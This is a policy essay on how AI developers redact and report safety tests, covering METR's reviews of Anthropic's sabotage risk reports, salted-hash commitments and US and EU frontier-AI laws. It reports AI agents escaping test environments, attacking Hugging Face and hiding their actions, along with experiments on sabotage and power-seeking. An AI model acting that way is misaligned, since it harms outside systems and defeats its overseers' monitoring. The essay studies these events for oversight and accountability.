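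Readers therefore learn that an incident is missing, but not whether Anthropic had a good reason to omit it. A company's own model can search a large archive quickly, but it can't settle that question, because the company trained it, chose what it could read and decided whether to print its answer.

The kind of information a developer withholds gives readers some idea of whether its claim of hazard is plausible. Attackers need details, so a developer with an honest concern about misuse should be able to remove a protocol or a prompt and still publish its conclusion, the number of tests and the approximate result. If it removes the conclusion or a whole category of failures, readers have more reason to suspect that it is trying to avoid embarrassment. There are exceptions, such as a safeguard weakness so simple that mentioning it reveals how to exploit it, and an outside reader should judge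 those cases.

### Ways to publish in part

A redaction is most useful when readers can see where it is, how long it is and why the developer made it. McCaslin and colleagues' sample, for instance, states that four steps of the model's answer, about 600 words, are missing. Marking redactions also shows readers that the developer did not quietly thin out the other sections. But a visible gap can draw attention. A black box next to the name of an obscure pathogen would show an attacker where to look, so the editor may have to remove the name too.

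McCaslin and colleagues propose a way to handle details that are too sensitive to publish. The developer leaves them out of its report, shows them to an independent party such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's attestation in the report. Under the STREAM standard, the developer then loses no marks for the omission. It can use this procedure for any detail it reasonably believes would be against the public interest to reveal, including kinds that the standard doesn't mention.

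An attestation can be very short. In its early 2026 risk assessment of four companies, METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This rules out the worst possibilities, that METR's findings rested on secret evidence or that the companies had removed something that contradicted them, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important. A statement that an outsider "reviewed" the material would be much less informative, because the outsider might have disagreed with it.

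Each outsider who holds the full version is also another target for thieves. In August 2026, METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. For the most dangerous material, a developer can let the reviewer read it on the company's premises but not keep a copy.

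Delaying publication makes sense for information that will stop being dangerous, such as a jailbreak that the developer is about to block, but the delay needs an end date. A developer that promises details "once the issue is resolved" decides for itself when that is. Security researchers set disclosure deadlines to solve this problem.

Publishing only an aggregate score keeps individual answers private, but it can also hide the result that matters. Suppose a test has 100 questions, 10 of which concern the one step that stops most attackers. An old model answers 50 of the other questions correctly and none of the 10. A new model answers the same 50 correctly and all 10. The new model scores only 60% to the old model's 50%, although it has removed the main obstacle. Separate scores for broad groups of questions would reveal the change. If naming the critical step would be dangerous, the developer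 can give that group a neutral label and explain it to an outside evaluator.

### Committing to a plan without revealing it

Readers of a test report often want to know whether the developer chose its pass mark before or after seeing the score. The developer could publish the whole plan in advance, but the plan may contain dangerous questions, and the model might learn about the test. The developer could instead give the plan to a trusted outsider, or publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, which doesn't require a trusted outsider.

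A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same document always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. The developer takes its plan *m*, adds a random string *r*, called a salt, and publishes

*c* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *m*),

where ‖ means that one string follows the other. After the tests it publishes *m* and *r*. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check that it matches *c*. To swap in a different plan, the developer would need two plans with the same hash, and nobody is publicly known to have found any two inputs that share a SHA-256 hash.

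The salt keeps outsiders from working out the plan by guessing. Suppose the plan is a standard sentence whose only unknown is a whole-number pass mark from 0% to 100%. Without a salt, an outsider who knows the sentence can hash all 101 versions in less than a second and see which one matches the published hash. With a secret random salt of 128 bits, each version has 2^128 possible hashes, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a trillion tries a second, a computer would need around 10^19 years to try every salt for one version. The salt has to be random and new each time, because a company name or a date would be as easy to guess as the pass mark.

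A developer that can never publish some parts of its plan can hash every part separately, each with its own salt, and publish the list of hashes. Later it reveals the harmless parts, such as the number of questions and the pass marks, and gives the dangerous questions and their salts to an outside evaluator. The evaluator can confirm that these match the original hashes, and the public can see how many parts remain secret.

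This proves only that the developer had a particular document by the time it published the hash. If the developer controls the web page, it could backdate the hash, so it should lodge a copy with someone else. It could also run the tests first and write the plan afterwards, or publish 20 hashes for 20 plans with different pass marks and reveal only the plan that its model passed. A rule that allowed one numbered plan per model, and required the developer to eventually reveal the plan behind every hash to the public or an evaluator, would prevent this selective disclosure. Detecting tests run before the hash was published would require access to the developer's records.

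A hash also can't show whether the tests were any good. The hash of a plan to ask a model ten easy questions looks much like the hash of a plan for a year of laboratory trials. Reuel and colleagues leave commitments made before a test to separate preregistration systems, because such commitments often don't appear in published results.

### What Anthropic withheld and what METR could say

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the most developed example of combining redaction with outside review. The first covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the danger that Anthropic's models might act against the company. Anthropic released the report in October 2025, together with METR's review and an internal one.

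Anthropic gave METR the complete and redacted versions of its report and asked it to comment publicly on what kind of material was missing, whether the stated reasons for removing it were right, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any missing passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had removed details of how it trains models and filters their data, how its models differ between generations, and how its internal research was going. METR thought the redactions were reasonable.

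METR did ask for one change. Part of the argument that Claude Opus 4 was safe depended on the model not being dramatically more capable than an earlier one, and Anthropic had removed the evidence for this. Anthropic kept the number secret, but at METR's request the final version explained that the company had given METR an estimate of how much the effective computing power behind the model had grown.

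The report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in early 2026, with five redacted passages. Anthropic said it redacted four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) corrects two of these explanations. One of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and the public safety passage also concerned Anthropic's operational security. METR judged that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

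METR also agreed with the report's main conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misconduct was "very low but not negligible". It thought several of the supporting arguments were weak, and said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. The withheld passages did not much influence its view.

METR changed its mind on particular points mostly because of private answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed for 4% of them and that people had done a basic check of those. METR then downgraded a significant objection to a minor one. Anthropic also said that an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than the company had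 reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

Anthropic's report left out this information without marking the omission. METR passed some of it on, but did not assess whether Anthropic had been right to leave out each thing it had shared privately. An outside reader who checks only the marked redactions can therefore miss the more important omissions. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on another part of Anthropic's February 2026 reporting, drew on evidence that the public had not seen, although the text under review had no specific redactions for METR to assess.

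The arrangement came under much greater strain in November 2026, when METR reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, after about 11 weeks of studying internal data and interviewing staff. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, gives METR's main estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR published this estimate freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

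METR had also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording was consistent with all of this, but a reader could have taken it to mean a speed-up of 1.3. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

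Whether the figure is slightly under or slightly over two could affect how Anthropic applies its own safety policy. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the company had decided not to share what was driving the speed-up because it was commercially sensitive and because publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This information is a real idea hazard if faster progress is dangerous, but a company weeks away from a planned public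 share sale would want to keep it from competitors anyway. An outsider can't tell how much each reason counted.

METR could disclose that the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without that right, it would have had to publish a bare estimate or nothing. But an attestation works best for a plain fact, such as whether a scan failed on 4% of environments. Much of the evidence on acceleration had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Another expert who read the same files might have reached a different figure, and METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

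## What the law requires developers to test and publish

No law required Anthropic to let METR check its redactions, but lawmakers have begun to set minimum duties for developers. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The state laws mainly require a developer to publish its own safety framework, follow it and report its findings. The European law also requires adequate testing. No US federal statute requires developers to do this reporting or testing.

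### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about four months to reach that figure. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

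The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The casualty and damage thresholds are much lower than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

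A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, protection of model weights and risks from internal use. The law doesn't specify which abilities to test, how thoroughly to test for them, or what result would make a model too dangerous to release. A developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, if it gave its reasons.

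Before or at release, every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement. The law encourages developers to match the industry's best reporting but doesn't require it, so the details that STREAM calls for are optional.

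These reports cover models that a company makes available to others, except those it shares mainly for evaluation. A company doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally, but a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the office must limit access to staff who need to know.

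The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law protects certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority, which gives officials a source of information the company doesn't control.

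A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, but the law doesn't require it to send that text to anyone. Anthropic gave similar explanations for its redactions in the report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR had to correct two of the five. Under SB 53, such an error could go unnoticed unless an official investigated.

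The law requires only "summaries" of assessments and results, so a developer can omit a test from its summary without marking a redaction. The main legal constraint on such omissions is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A large developer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek.

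### New York and Illinois

New York rewrote its RAISE Act in March 2026 to follow California's law more closely. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the rewritten act uses the same 10^26 threshold and also requires a transparency report at or before release. Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the law.

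New York gives developers less time to report incidents, requiring them to disclose an incident within 72 hours, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write detailed rules, which could matter more than the shorter deadline. If the office specified what a useful summary must contain, it could make reports more informative without another law.

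Illinois adopted its law, SB 315, in July 2026. It resembles California's but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law. The bill also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315*. An audit could reveal that a developer never ran a test it had promised, which a reader of its system card might not notice.

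An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. Auditors would have checked yearly whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give a new profession time to grow. The enacted law requires only that a developer's framework describe how the developer approaches the use of third parties. Illinois will therefore need enough qualified auditors two years sooner than California would have under the draft. Developers covered by the Illinois law also hire their own auditors, which gives the auditors a financial reason to avoid offending them.

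According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three state laws together amount to a de facto national standard because the leading developers offer their models nationwide. A developer is unlikely to prepare a worse system card for other states.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks. It must also evaluate the model using state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, so faithfully running a poor test of its own choosing isn't enough.

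The Act's language is broad, and the code of practice fills in much of the detail. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way. Signatories agree to try hard to draw out a model's abilities and, in many cases, to bring in independent evaluators. The code's 20-day guideline for testing helps define an adequate evaluation.

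Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office a full model report by the time they release the model in Europe. The report explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would change that conclusion. It also includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These examples should allow the AI Office to judge the tests. Readers of system cards often lack such material, and Reed and colleagues found no sample question in any of the three public reports they studied.

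The public is entitled to much less than the officials who receive the full report. Under the code, signatories publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove information that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Officials who receive the full report have legal duties of confidentiality.

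Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. California's maximum of $1 million would be a minor expense for such a company. However, fines for repeated violations could add up, and a public finding that the company had broken the law might do more damage than the fine.

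| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Developers of models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
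| Duty to test | Follow the developer's own framework | Follow the developer's own framework | The same, with a yearly independent audit | Evaluate to the state of the art |
| What the public gets | Framework, and summaries of risk assessments and results | Framework and transparency report | Framework, transparency reports and information from audits | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
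| What officials get | Internal-use summaries, and incident reports within 15 days | Incident reports within 72 hours | Incident reports | Full model report and incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | A civil penalty, with a separate limit for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

### Reports for the public and reports for officials

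Europe's approach has an advantage when the evidence is dangerous, because a developer can show officials a model's complete answer to a weapons question, or explain exactly how someone got past a filter, without giving criminals the same information. Developers can also show officials trade secrets without revealing them to rivals. The law can therefore demand far more evidence than a developer could reasonably publish.

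Confidential reports may also survive legal challenges more easily. xAI sued to block another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company claims the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and forces it to speak in violation of the First, according to Bahrad Sokhansanj's commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. He thinks developers could raise similar arguments against other transparency laws. A confidential report would at least weaken the trade secret argument, because competitors wouldn't see the secrets.

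When a report is confidential, the public can't tell what officials did with it. An understaffed agency might file it unread, or a government that wanted its AI companies to grow might overlook a serious problem. Public reports reach people with different skills and loyalties, who don't need permission to criticise a developer. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, depended on documents that OpenAI had published.

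Officials may also have trouble getting private information. California served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026 about incidents involving its models, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI replied to the state's subpoenas with a little public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If the allegation is true, even the state's attorney general could not quickly get a full account.

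Public and confidential reports work best together. A developer can publish its conclusions, methods and approximate results, and give officials the material that supports them. California requires something like this for incidents and internal use, but its officials don't automatically receive the full version of a redacted system card. Europe's AI Office gets the full version, but the public may get too little to judge whether the office is doing its job. California could require developers to send officials every unredacted report, and Europe could require a public summary every time, without giving attackers anything useful.

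### The federal government

Federal policy relies on voluntary cooperation. Under the June 2026 executive order, the government can request up to 30 days' early access to certain models, but developers can legally decline. In September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is also voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

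Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported in mid-November that some members of Congress were proposing to go further and require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. Like the Illinois law, this would rely on outsiders, but they would examine the models themselves as well as the developer's compliance.

A federal law could also weaken the existing rules by replacing the state laws with milder ones. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Developers reasonably complain that they have to follow several sets of rules, but this complaint is weaker now that the three states' laws are so similar. The case for replacing them would be stronger if the federal law also required adequate tests, which none of the three states does.

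In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its agents had attacked Hugging Face by then, so the company had reason to show that it took the incident seriously. A large developer can also benefit from strict rules if smaller rivals find them harder to meet, though SB 53's revenue limit reduces that effect.

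### Reporting a test and running an adequate one

Suppose a large developer commits in its framework to one test of hacking ability, a set of multiple-choice questions about computer security. The developer runs the test, gets a low score and concludes that the model falls below its threshold. On release day it publishes a truthful summary and discloses that no outside evaluator took part.

The developer has probably complied with SB 53, but it has learned very little about whether the model can break into a network. An Illinois auditor could confirm that the developer ran the test it promised, but may have no power to demand a practice network in place of the questions. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The audit does provide that verification, but the developer still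 writes most of the standard that the auditor applies.

The European AI Office could object to a multiple-choice test because such tests are no longer the state of the art when outside groups run simulated attacks with dozens of steps. It could ask why the developer didn't do the same. The office would need staff who understood the field well enough to press the point, and the developer could dispute what the state of the art was on the day it ran the test.

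Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks can also discourage them from making ambitious promises. A developer that promises ten difficult tests and runs nine has broken California law, while one that promises a single easy test and runs it has not. Economists warn of a similar effect when the law requires firms to disclose results but not to test. Public criticism can encourage stronger promises, because a framework with one easy test would embarrass a leading company, but a company that few people watch has less reason to fear it.

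A serious argument for California's approach is that a published framework lets a company's own specialists change the tests as models improve, and lets everyone see the change. Legislators in 2025 would have struggled to choose tests that were still useful in late 2026, because by then the best models had saturated several of the tests available in 2025. A law that named a particular test would have forced developers to keep running it after it stopped being informative. The EU avoids naming tests by referring to the state of the art, but this leaves developers less sure of what they must do.

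The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how a vague framework weakens the law. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping promised safeguards, which would violate SB 53 because the law requires large developers to comply with their frameworks. OpenAI defended itself with its own reading of a rule that it conceded was ambiguous. The law's good-faith exception wouldn't have settled the matter, since it protects statements and not breaches of a framework. But before a court could find a breach, it would have to decide what the framework required, and OpenAI's reading would have been one plausible answer.

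Lawmakers could reduce this problem without choosing the tests themselves. They could require a developer to state in advance what result would lead it to add safeguards or stop, and to give an outside evaluator enough time and access to challenge a reassuring result. They could also let a regulator reject a framework that was too vague to enforce. Each step would give officials more control over decisions companies now make, and a regulator with poor judgement could insist on the wrong precautions. But officials could at least ask whether a test was good enough, whereas the state laws mostly let them ask only whether the company did what it said it would.

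### California's suit against OpenAI

California brought its first major case over these incidents on 16 November 2026, and Reuters describes it as the first by any state over the cyberattacks. The state Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and of creating a public nuisance. Neither claim arises directly under SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff cite a breach of another statute as evidence of an unlawful practice.

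Much of the alleged conduct still resembles what SB 53 prohibits. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances of secure test environments and constant monitoring, and that it failed to follow its internal policies. It also alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

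SB 53's definitions may help explain the choice of older laws. Most of its categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the Hugging Face attack caused nothing on that scale. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. The agents were taking a hacking test and tried to hide what they had done, so lawyers could argue either way about whether this category applies. A claim about misleading assurances doesn't depend on that question.

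According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named OpenAI organisations would together owe $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court also counted misleading statements to individual customers. The state's more important demands are for a court order changing how OpenAI develops and tests its models, and for any profits from unlawful conduct.

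Private groups are trying a similar approach. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies over attacks and other incidents in which models acted without human control. The nonprofits can't seek penalties under SB 53 because only the Attorney General can. They treat loss of control as an industry-wide problem, which also answers part of OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out.

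These cases give voluntary promises more legal weight than they appear to have. A company that signs an unenforceable accord or publishes a reassuring blog post may later have to defend it in court as a statement to consumers. Some companies may respond by promising less, and others by checking more carefully that their promises are true.

California's claims were unproven when the state filed them, and OpenAI disputes the state's account. If California wins, a judge could order the company to isolate its test environments and watch its agents more closely. That would make testing safer for people outside the company, but the judge might not specify which dangerous abilities OpenAI must test for or how hard its testers must try to find them.
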